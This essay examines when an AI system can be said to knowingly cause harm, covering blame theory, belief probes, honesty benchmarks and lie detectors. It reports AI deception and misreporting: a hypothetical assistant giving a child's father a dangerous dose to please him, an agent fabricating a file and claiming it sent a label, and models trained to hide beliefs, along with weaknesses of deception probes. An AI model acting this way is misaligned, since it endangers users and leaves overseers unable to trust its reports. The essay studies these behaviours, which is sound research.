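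Sher thinks Alessandra is responsible because her failure to remember fell below the standard for someone in her position and came from the attitudes and habits of mind that make her the person she is. In his view, responsibility for an act can rest on the agent's whole psychology, including the parts the agent is unaware of.

This fits how people react to lapses. Harman also thinks that a parent who forgets to pick up a child from school is to blame, even after taking precautions everyone would consider reasonable. In another of her examples, someone smells gas during a blackout and lights a match to see the way out, without realizing it could cause an explosion.

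Sher's account is least convincing about control. Alessandra could not have decided to remember the dog, because she would have had to be thinking of it already. She forgot it because she was so absorbed in her children's troubles, and the trait behind that may be a good one. Arpaly's account doesn't help much here, because devoted parents sometimes forget too. Perhaps people mostly want Alessandra to feel terrible, pay the vet and never do it again, and it isn't clear how much blame that involves.

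### Whether knowledge changes the act or only the blame

All of these arguments are about whether an agent is to blame for an act that is assumed to be wrong. Knowledge could also affect whether the act is wrong at all. Zimmerman accepts this, but objectivists about wrongness deny it.

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning. Whether an act is permissible depends on the considerations for and against it, which are usually the same whatever the agent's motives. Its meaning is the significance that the agent's reasons have for other people, and blame is a response to that meaning. If someone visits a sick aunt only to be remembered in her will, the visit is permissible, but the aunt would have good reason to think differently of her visitor.

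Scanlon's main opponents defend the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is harder to justify a harm one intends than an equal harm one merely foresees. The usual example has two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians who live nearby. The other drops the same bomb on the same place in order to kill those civilians and demoralize the enemy. Scanlon thinks the pilots' aims do not determine whether the raid is permissible, though they matter a great deal to how we should judge the pilots.

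Warren Quinn, who defended a version of the doctrine in 1989, thought the pilots' aims could also affect whether a bombing is permissible. The pilot who wants to spread terror needs the civilians and uses their deaths for his own purposes, and Quinn held that people have a particular claim not to be used in this way. The pilot who wants to destroy the factory would succeed just as well if everyone nearby had moved out.

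Ordinary people judge a harm as worse when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. But Cushman and Young (2011) found that this distinction also affects nonmoral judgments, and that it seems to influence moral judgment through those nonmoral judgments. So the common reaction to the two pilots is only weak evidence for a moral principle like Quinn's.

Both pilots know that civilians will die, so even if Quinn is right, the doctrine doesn't show that knowing alone makes an act worse. Assistant B illustrates the point. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a rough test for intention: an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. In one example, Louis bombs a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus and get an inheritance. Sibella is sitting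 there too, but Louis would have planted the bomb even if it had no effect on her, so he intends only Rufus's death.

B would presumably have answered 10 even if that dose had been harmless, because that was the answer the father wanted to hear. By this test, B did not intend the injury. The answer is still impermissible under the doctrine of double effect, which also requires a sufficiently good reason for causing a foreseen harm, and pleasing the father is not nearly good enough.

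Deception is one clear case where knowledge changes the act itself. A pharmacist who says 10 while believing the dose is 5 has lied, which wrongs the father even if the girl comes to no harm. Apart from wrongs like this, which are partly defined by what the agent believes, the case that knowledge makes the agent more blameworthy is stronger than the case that it makes the act more wrong.

### Putting a number on blame

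Computer scientists have tried to define blame precisely enough to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with a number between 0 and 1 that they call the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has responsibility 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Someone whose act was not a cause of the outcome has responsibility 0.

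An agent's degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. Its degree of blame is the average of the responsibility it would have in each situation it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each situation was.

Imagine a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and none of the men knows which is which. They all fire, and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have responsibility 0. But each man thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his was the loaded rifle, so each has the same degree of blame:

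(1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × 0) = 1/10

The two numbers can be at opposite extremes. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0, and these values are reversed for one who was wrongly certain that he had the live bullets.

Chockler and Halpern intended these definitions to leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives. They note that President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted reprehensibly also requires asking what else he could have done.

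Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in the alternatives. They compare what the agent did with something else the agent could have done, and ask how much likelier it made the bad outcome. They then apply a discount if the alternative would have been costly. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, most people would not blame him for Tom's death. In slightly simplified notation:

Blameworthiness = (*p* − *q*) × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

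Here *p* is the probability of the outcome given what the agent did, and *q* is its probability under the alternative. If *q* is larger than *p*, the difference counts as zero. The alternative's extra cost to the agent is *c*, which is zero if the alternative would have been no more costly. The person making the assessment chooses *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. A larger *N* makes a high cost less of an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the highest score counts.

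In one example, six people will die unless a man pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five of them will die anyway, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 chance of dying. He does nothing, and all six die. For the five, *p* and *q* are both 1, so his blameworthiness for their deaths is 0. For the sixth, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.2. If pulling the lever would have taken no effort, his blameworthiness for that death is 0.8. If the lever was stiff and pulling it would have taken 2 units of effort, with *N* set at 10, his blameworthiness is 0.8 × 8/10, or 0.64.

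Now suppose he thought the lever was disconnected. He would then have been certain that the sixth person would die whatever he did, so *p* and *q* are both 1 and his blameworthiness drops to 0. Anne also scores 0 for poisoning Bill, because she saw no chance that her sugar would hurt him. Alice, who thought the powder was as likely to be cyanide as sugar, scores 0.5 if she was sure that cyanide would poison Bob and could have left the powder out without giving anything up.

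A score of 0 seems right for Anne but wrong for many other people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a driver who has had several beers, is confident that he won't have an accident, and runs someone over. Another is a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. In such cases, they would replace the agent's own probabilities with the ones he should have had. If a glance would have shown the man at the lever that it was connected, his score for the sixth death goes back up to 0.8, or 0.64 if the lever was stiff.

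The formula accepts whatever probabilities the assessor enters, so it cannot settle when to replace the agent's own probabilities with the ones the agent should have had. Rosen would keep the agent's own unless the failure to find out resulted from something the agent did knowing it was wrong. Sher would be much readier to replace them. Chockler and Halpern face the same choice and mention a third option, the probabilities the agent has after seeing what happened. They note that different legal theories have used each of the three.

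On moral ignorance, the formula is closer to Harman's view. It has no term for whether the agent believes the act is wrong, so the slaveholder's sincere approval of slavery doesn't lower his score. But his score would be lower if the assessor counted lost income as a cost, because freeing his slaves would be expensive.

Each score also applies to only one outcome. In the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. By this definition, whoever diverts the trolley is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if diverting it was the right thing to do. The formula can also give strangely low scores to members of a group. If every fisherman reasonably expects the others to overfish, each may bear almost no blame for the collapse of the fish stock, although together they could have prevented it.

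### What people count when they judge

Cushman (2008) begins *Crime and punishment* with two men who drive home drunk on a snowy day and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits and kills a girl and faces between two and a half and 15 years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, yet few people would want them to receive the same punishment.

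Cushman tested this with eight short stories, each written in eight versions. In one story, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. Its versions varied whether Jenny thought the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behavior was, how permissible it was, how much blame the character deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each factor explained.

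| Judgment | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Jenny's beliefs counted most in all four judgments. Cushman finds this intuitive because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you don't want to hurt them, but not wrong to serve an ordinary cake while idly hoping it is poisoned. The outcome mattered mainly to blame and punishment, and people assigned a little blame even for pure accidents. The exact percentages depend on the stories. The harm in these was only a burned hand, and the outcome might have counted for more if some versions had ended in a death.

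In a further experiment, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who happens to let go of the metal in time but then picks up a different piece and is burned by that. People blamed Jenny *less* than when nobody got hurt. Cushman's explanation is that people judge in two ways at once, by looking for whoever caused a harm and by considering what the agent believed and wanted. On this account, people blame Jenny less when they see that she didn't cause the burn, but when there is no burn, they have no cause to look for and judge her by her state of mind alone. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, a 2022 study that recorded people's mouse movements as they chose a punishment, supports part of this. How much intent mattered depended on whether the agent had caused the outcome, but not on whether the outcome was harmful.

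None of this shows that people are wrong to punish Peter more than Hal. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether luck should affect what people deserve, and there is no independent measure of the right punishment to compare people's ratings with.

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) found that intent inflates people's estimates of harm. Baez and colleagues later found the same among judges and attorneys. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes two of Ames and Fiske's experiments. In one, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment lowered his employees' pay. Those told that he did it intentionally rated the harm 39% higher than those told it was an accident. This result alone doesn't show that they misjudged the harm. Losing money may really be worse when your boss intended it, because he has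 also betrayed you.

The other experiment makes that reading much less plausible. In it, 55 people learned about a man who had diverted a river and caused a water shortage, then briefly saw an itemized list of the damages and estimated the total. The correct answer was $2,862. People who thought he had done it by accident estimated $2,753 on average, and those who thought he had done it on purpose estimated $5,120. A sense of betrayal can't change the sum of a list of prices. People also weren't just adding a penalty, because they still overestimated when the researchers asked about punitive damages separately, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports. The overestimates persisted even when Ames and Fiske rewarded people for accuracy. In their analysis, the desire to blame someone accounted for the whole effect.

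The error can also run in the opposite direction. *Mental states*, a review of this research by Kupfer and colleagues (2026), describes "backwards inference", in which people work back from how an act turned out to what the agent must have been thinking. An investigator who has just read about two girls in hospital may be too ready to conclude that the chatbot knew. Assessing the harm first guards against exaggerating it, but could make this mistake more likely. It would be safer to have one person assess the injuries and another, who hasn't heard how serious they were, examine the evidence of what the system represented.

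## What it takes for an AI system to know

Anyone looking for evidence that a system knew something needs to be clear about what counts as knowing. "The model knew the right dose" could mean that the dose was stored somewhere in its weights, or that this information was active in its processing as it chose its answer.

### From stored information to knowledge

Assistant B's weights store the correct dose of 5 millilitres all the time, even when B is writing a poem. This shows that B could produce the right dose in suitable circumstances, but we can't use it to tell whether B did a harm knowingly or by oversight.

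When a representation is active in the present conversation, an investigator can also say when the information was present. As B processes the father's question, its activations may come to encode the 5, which would place the figure there while B was writing its reply. The 5 need not have come from the weights. If B had just opened the drug's label, the 5 would have come from the label's text.

Even a representation that is active in a model may not affect what the model does. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress in their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that decoding information from a model does not show that the model uses it. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations encoded the state of the board. When the researchers altered that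 encoding, the model's behavior changed, which is evidence that the model was using it.

A belief affects an AI system's output across many tasks. If a system believes that the dose of a medicine is 5, that number should affect its output when it calculates how long a bottle will last, checks a prescription or warns a parent about an overdose.

Knowledge also requires the belief to be true. Philosophers usually add that it must be well founded, not a lucky guess, but this matters little for blame. If B had taken the 5 from a misprint that happened to be right, it would still have given the father a figure that it represented as wrong. So nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether a system has anything like a belief.

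### Four conditions for something like a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions concern what happens inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. An economist can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money. Researchers can, however, read and alter a model's activations, which they can't do with a person's thoughts.

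The first is **accuracy**. The representation should mostly match the facts on questions the model ought to get right, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But other properties match the facts too, so a probe that seems to detect "true" may really be detecting "easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

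**Coherence** means that the representations are logically consistent and stay the same when the wording changes. If B represents 5 millilitres as the right dose, it should represent 10 as wrong, and it should do the same when the doses are given in teaspoons. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent system should not represent the number as both even and odd. Coherence is not enough on its own, because representations that tracked what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, would also be fairly coherent.

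**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from drug doses to geography. The requirement is partly practical, since a probe is most useful where nobody already has the answer. A study cited by Herrmann and Levinstein offers weak evidence against uniformity, because truth seemed to be encoded differently for positive and negative statements about cities.

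The last condition is **use**. The model must tend to draw on the representation when it produces its output, as a person draws on a belief. Suppose a model picks an umbrella over a newspaper to take out in the rain. Researchers then alter the activations that encode "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they encode it as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

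Use is the most important criterion for calling a harm knowing. A representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting anything the model did. The 5 in B's activations would then be like a warning label that a pharmacist never looked at, so he did not go ahead in spite of the warning.

B is a difficult test of this condition because it answers 10, so the 5 did not determine its answer. But what people know often doesn't determine what they do. The plant manager who vents chlorine, aware that a man will almost certainly die, has a reason to stop and goes ahead anyway. In B's case, it would be enough to show that the 5 affected the process that chose the answer but was outweighed by the father's preference.

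Researchers could look for this by weakening the preference. Suppose B answers 5 to a father who is only guessing that the dose is 10. If researchers then alter B's representation of the dose and it answers 10 to him too, B was using that representation. A more confident father might still trigger agreement through a process that doesn't use the representation, so the experiment would need to test several levels of confidence in between.

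Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is hard to test in general whether a model uses a belief. True beliefs would equally help a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would produce very different text. Predicting how a belief should affect a model's output requires knowing what else drives that output, and nobody yet understands that well enough.

### How firmly models hold planted facts

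If a belief affects what a system does across many tasks, it should be possible to distinguish one from a recited line. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this by planting falsehoods in a model and measuring how deeply they took hold. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. One of the 24 was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

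They planted each false fact by putting a persuasive account of it in the model's instructions, by editing the weights associated with it, or by training the model further on 40,000 invented documents from a world in which it was true.

Then they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but nobody mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the falsehood, or having a second model argue against it for four turns.

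Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Both the instructions and the documents got the model to use most of the falsehoods in its work. When challenged, models that had the falsehood in their instructions often dropped it, while models trained on the documents often defended it and usually kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims. Reasoning at length made little difference to how often a second model, Qwen3-32B, kept its planted falsehoods.

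Assistant A's wrong dose probably resembles a fact planted by documents, since A absorbed it in training. The father's 10 appears only in the conversation, so it is more like a fact planted by instructions. B might use it in every later calculation and still abandon it when first seriously challenged. An investigator who checked only whether the assistant kept using 10 could easily mistake B for A.

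The results from probes were less clear. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the falsehoods planted by documents or instructions as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, to separate planted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones planted by documents. Even when a probe can separate the two, the model may still believe the falsehood. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

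### Three rival accounts of belief

Some philosophers think it isn't necessary to look inside the system. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians? (2024)* describes this view, called interpretationism. It holds that for a system to have beliefs and desires is just for it to behave in ways that make sense if we assume it has them and is rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard example is a chess program. The easiest way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to protect its queen and believes a bishop is under threat.

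This approach can distinguish the two assistants from their answers alone. Only B's answer depends on what the parent wants to hear, which makes sense if B believes the dose is 5 but deceives the father to please him. The answers fit equally well if B is gullible, so that it wants to tell the truth but comes to believe whatever the parent believes. More behavior might help decide between these explanations. If B told the father 10 but wrote 5 in a private note to a nurse during the same conversation, gullibility would be a poor explanation. Interpretationism is a reasonable way to begin, but when two explanations fit the behavior equally well, an assessor has good reason to look inside the system.

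Another objection is that B is only playing a part. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, because it has learned to continue text in which such characters appear. On their view, it makes little sense to speak of the chatbot's own beliefs, so it can't literally lie or make an honest mistake, though its character can do either.

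A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. So a question about what a model "had in mind" may have no answer.

A and B still differ under the role-play account. A's character sincerely gives the wrong dose and will do so however often someone regenerates the reply. B's character adjusts the falsehood to the listener, so asking as a different parent can expose it. The model must also encode the right dose somewhere to voice B's character, who knows the right dose and hides it.

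*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica (2024)*, which also defends the role-play view, concedes that little distinguishes role play from the real thing when a chatbot answers factual questions. It treats goals differently because it holds that a simple chatbot has no needs or desires of its own. The objection therefore weakens the claim that B *wanted* to please the father more than the claim that it had the right dose. Shanahan and colleagues note that role play can still have real consequences, since someone tricked into sending real money would hardly care that the agent was playing a role. They were writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and they were unsure how well the account fits after that training.

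Skeptics deny that AI systems know anything. Freire and colleagues report that, according to Goddu and colleagues, language models generate text without any grounded grasp of meaning or truth, and crediting them with even part of human knowledge is dangerous because it hides their limitations. Skeptics often argue that a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein think this argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth because that helped them reproduce.

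That reply doesn't address Fenoglio's skepticism in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026). Fenoglio argues that asserting something means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge and hold the speaker accountable for. On this view, a language model lacks the standing to make such commitments, however capable it is, and no test of its behavior or activations could show otherwise. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that standing.

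If Fenoglio is right, B never asserted that the dose was 10, and calling its answer a lie would be misleading. Even so, we can ask whether B's activations encoded the 5 and whether the 5 affected its output. The answers are enough to predict what B will do next, but they may not be enough to assign blame. It is therefore safer to write "represented" in a finding and leave "believed" to the argument about blame.

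### Cases on the boundary

Suppose B, working as an agent, orders 10 millilitres from the pharmacy while handling many other tasks. If asked, it would have stated the correct dose of 5 millilitres, but nothing in its activations encoded that number when it sent the order. Philosophers call a belief dispositional if someone has it even while asleep, and occurrent if it is active at the moment. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* considers an argument that language models could have only occurrent beliefs, because their weights stop changing after training and so cannot respond to new evidence.

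An agent does harm knowingly only if its knowledge is occurrent, meaning that it is thinking of what it knows when it acts. Otherwise it is like Alessandra, who could have told anyone that her dog was in the car but was not thinking about it. Asking the agent afterward proves little, because the question itself can prompt it to consider the 5. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when they asked it to critique a text that stated it.

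A model's view can also shift as its context grows. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation and start afresh in the next one, and they leave open how stable a belief has to be. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), for example, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

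The father's confidence might likewise shift B from 5 to 10 before it replies. A finding that B "knew" would then be only partly true, and the investigator should report B's state before and after the shift.

When a model plays a character, its false statements may deceive nobody. Smith and colleagues took a prompt from an existing honesty test that cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini told him everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. If the father had asked B for a scene in which a careless pharmacist recommends 10 millilitres, B could represent the right dose, write the wrong one and do nothing wrong. We therefore also need to establish whether B represented that a real parent would act on the number.

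A character can also hide information the model has. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a model might deceive by switching to an ignorant character, so that no character ever lies. An investigator should therefore ask what the model represented, not only what its character seemed to believe.

The hardest case is knowledge divided among several agents. Suppose one agent reads the drug's label and encodes the right dose, 5, another reads the father's message and writes an order for 10, and a third sends the order. Together they have all the information needed to recognize the danger, but no single agent represents that the order is for twice the right dose.

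Simply adding the two agents' representations together would wrongly turn almost every accident in a large system into a knowing harm. The use condition suggests asking instead whether the 5 ever reached the agent that wrote the order. If the first agent passed it on, the second had it in its context, and an investigator can examine that agent as if it had worked alone. If the figure never arrived, no agent knew, and the fault may lie with whoever connected them. The exception is when the first agent represented that the second was about to order 10 and left the 5 out of its message. In that case the first agent did knowing harm, even though it ordered nothing.

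### Moral knowledge and moral fluency

A system that has all the facts may still not represent its act as wrong. Chatbots write fluently about ethics. Recent studies have found that many people prefer chatbots' moral reasoning to other people's, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

A roadmap that Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 separates moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs. Competence means producing them on the basis of the considerations that are morally relevant. The roadmap identifies three obstacles to testing for competence:

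- **Imitation.** A model may be repeating arguments from its training text. Testers need unfamiliar cases, and the roadmap offers one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother.
- **Many considerations at once.** Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should respond to the first change and ignore the second.
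- **Pluralism.** Moral norms vary between cultures, and a model can produce answers from several incompatible moral outlooks without holding steadily to any of them.

Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

Most existing tests don't address this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's verdicts match human ones. Some also examine the model's stated reasons, but *Position (2026)* reports that these evaluations don't check whether the reasons support the decision. Such a check would apply the use condition to moral reasons.

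In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) studied models' decisions rather than their explanations. They gave nine leading models three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but the evidence suggests that waiting will allow a harmful spill. The researchers wrote the scenario in five wordings with identical facts, and at five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times.

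Across the three jobs, changing only the wording could shift how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. An agent that nearly always intervenes under one wording and almost never under another can't be responding reliably to the harm.

That is good evidence against moral competence but weaker evidence about moral knowledge. The experiment recorded only what the models did, so it can't distinguish a model with no stable view of right and wrong from one that has a stable view but acts on it inconsistently. The researchers also designed these dilemmas so that both options were defensible. Models may well be more consistent about clear wrongs, such as endangering a child to please her father. To show that B knew its answer was wrong, an investigator would need evidence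 that something in B classed the answer as wrong at the time and could affect what B wrote.

### A working standard

A finding that an AI system knew should state three things:

1. **The proposition.** What did the system represent, and how likely did it represent it to be? The proposition may concern a fact, a prohibition or the wrongness of the act, and it must be true.
2. **The moment.** Was the representation active when the system produced the act? Information in the weights is not enough, and neither is a correct answer to a question that someone asked later.
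3. **The role.** Did the representation steer the act, was it outweighed, or was it idle? It steers the act when a system picks a false figure because it is false. It is outweighed when it counts against the act but something else prevails. If it was idle, the harm was not a knowing one.

The finding about assistant B would be that it represented 5 millilitres as the correct dose and 10 as dangerous to a child, that both representations were active while it wrote its reply, and that the father's preference outweighed them. If the investigator can establish only that the correct dose was stored in B's weights, they should find that B had the information, not that it knew.

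## Testing whether a model knew

It is easiest to test whether a model knew that a statement was false. A tester can ask the model the same question when it has no reason to mislead anyone, then compare the two answers. It is harder to test whether a model knew that an action was harmful, and most of the evidence comes from staged scenarios and models' written reasoning.

### Comparing a statement with a belief

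Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this comparison into a standard test with 1,500 items. Each item concerns a claim with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. If the dosing case were an item, the test would run like this:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer. The father says he would like to hear that 10 millilitres is right, and the model confirms it.
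2. In separate conversations, the tester asks the same model for the dose in a neutral way, three times. For yes-or-no claims, the tester adds two related questions that a model with a real belief should answer consistently. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. A second language model reads the replies and reduces each to a value, here 10 under pressure and 5 without it. If the values differ, the reply under pressure counts as a lie.
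4. The tester separately compares the neutral answer with the truth, which gives a score for accuracy.

Assistant A would answer 10 every time, so it would be honest but inaccurate, while Assistant B would be accurate but lying. Many earlier tests of "truthfulness" only compared a model's answers with the facts, so a model could seem more honest just because it knew more.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the best-known ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of items, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. None was plainly honest on more than 46% of items, because they also dodged many questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

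The best scores are now much higher. In October 2026, the top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished items, was 96.28 out of 100. The top score on an earlier version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*, was nearly the same in September 2025, at 96.13. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33 when it reasoned before answering.

These scores overstate how honest the models are, because they give the share of items on which a model did not lie. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs both count in a model's favor, and according to Scale Labs they make up roughly 25% to 35% of results across models. A model with a score of 96 and 30% of its results in that group would give a direct, honest answer only 66% of the time. The blog post *Smarter Models Lie Less* also objects that a model looks better if it avoids answering.

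A lie on MASK is good evidence that the model had the right answer available, but weaker evidence that this answer was active when the model gave the wrong one, because the tester measures the belief in a different conversation. MASK excludes prompts that claim new evidence, since those could honestly change a model's view, but a father who sounds sure of the dose comes close to providing such evidence. MASK also ignores lies of omission, and it assumes an intent to mislead from the situation without checking for one. Its automatic verdict matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. That is accurate enough to compare models over hundreds of items, but not to establish that a model lied in a single reply.

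An agent's log can help establish what the model had been told and when. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps and added pressures such as a corrupted file or a notice threatening the agent's future use. An automated judge compared each agent's report to the user with what the agent had observed by then. If a command failed, the agent counted as knowing this only from its next turn.

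In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label's file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro misled users most often. GPT-6 Astra rarely did, and the judge found no clear case for Claude Opus 5. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested. It assessed whether a report was misleading, not whether the agent meant to mislead, so intent is unclear in some cases. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. It could have been hiding the failure or could have lost track of what it had done.

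### How lie detectors work

Investigators often want to know whether a single reply was a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares four ways to find out. All three researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

One detector is an ordinary probe trained on a model's activations. The researchers told the model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others.

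A second detector asks the model, "Did you lie in the last message?" The model may well say no, so the detector ignores the answer and applies a probe to the model's activations as it answers. Another asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and checks the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" for a pattern that suggests lying. The last is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the chain of thought and the reply and judges whether the model lied.

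Cooney and colleagues first tried the four detectors on 31 openly available models prompted to lie about trivia. All four tended to work better on more capable models. But lies told on instruction may differ greatly from lies a model has learned to tell. Learned lies are harder to study because researchers need to be sure that they are lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that these models believed anything other than what they said.

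So they trained 13 of their own, each with a hidden belief or habit that it would deny when asked. They kept only the replies in which the model's chain of thought clearly showed what it was hiding. They also checked whether some of these beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks. One model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine *allée*, although nothing in the request indicated that the speaker was a woman. The versions built on the newer of two base models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of such tasks. This check is close to the test of use that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs.

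The table shows the scores for three of the detectors. Each score is the average of the share of lies the detector caught and the share of honest replies it cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

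The language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the learned lies. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the chain of thought. They acknowledge the problem, which is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some way of detecting the lie.

Published accuracy figures can also be unreliable. One earlier probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and corrected an error in how the threshold was set, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes but may be useful alongside other evidence.

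### What probes detect instead of lies

A probe finds whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be dishonesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem using 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the models as ordinary assistants and half from the same models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant, even if it suited the character. This definition is odd because it doesn't require anyone to be deceived, but it's useful for finding out whether the model had the truth available.

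Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at ranking true answers above false ones, but a probe could score well just by detecting an instruction. All the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, and none of the true ones did. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction, the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

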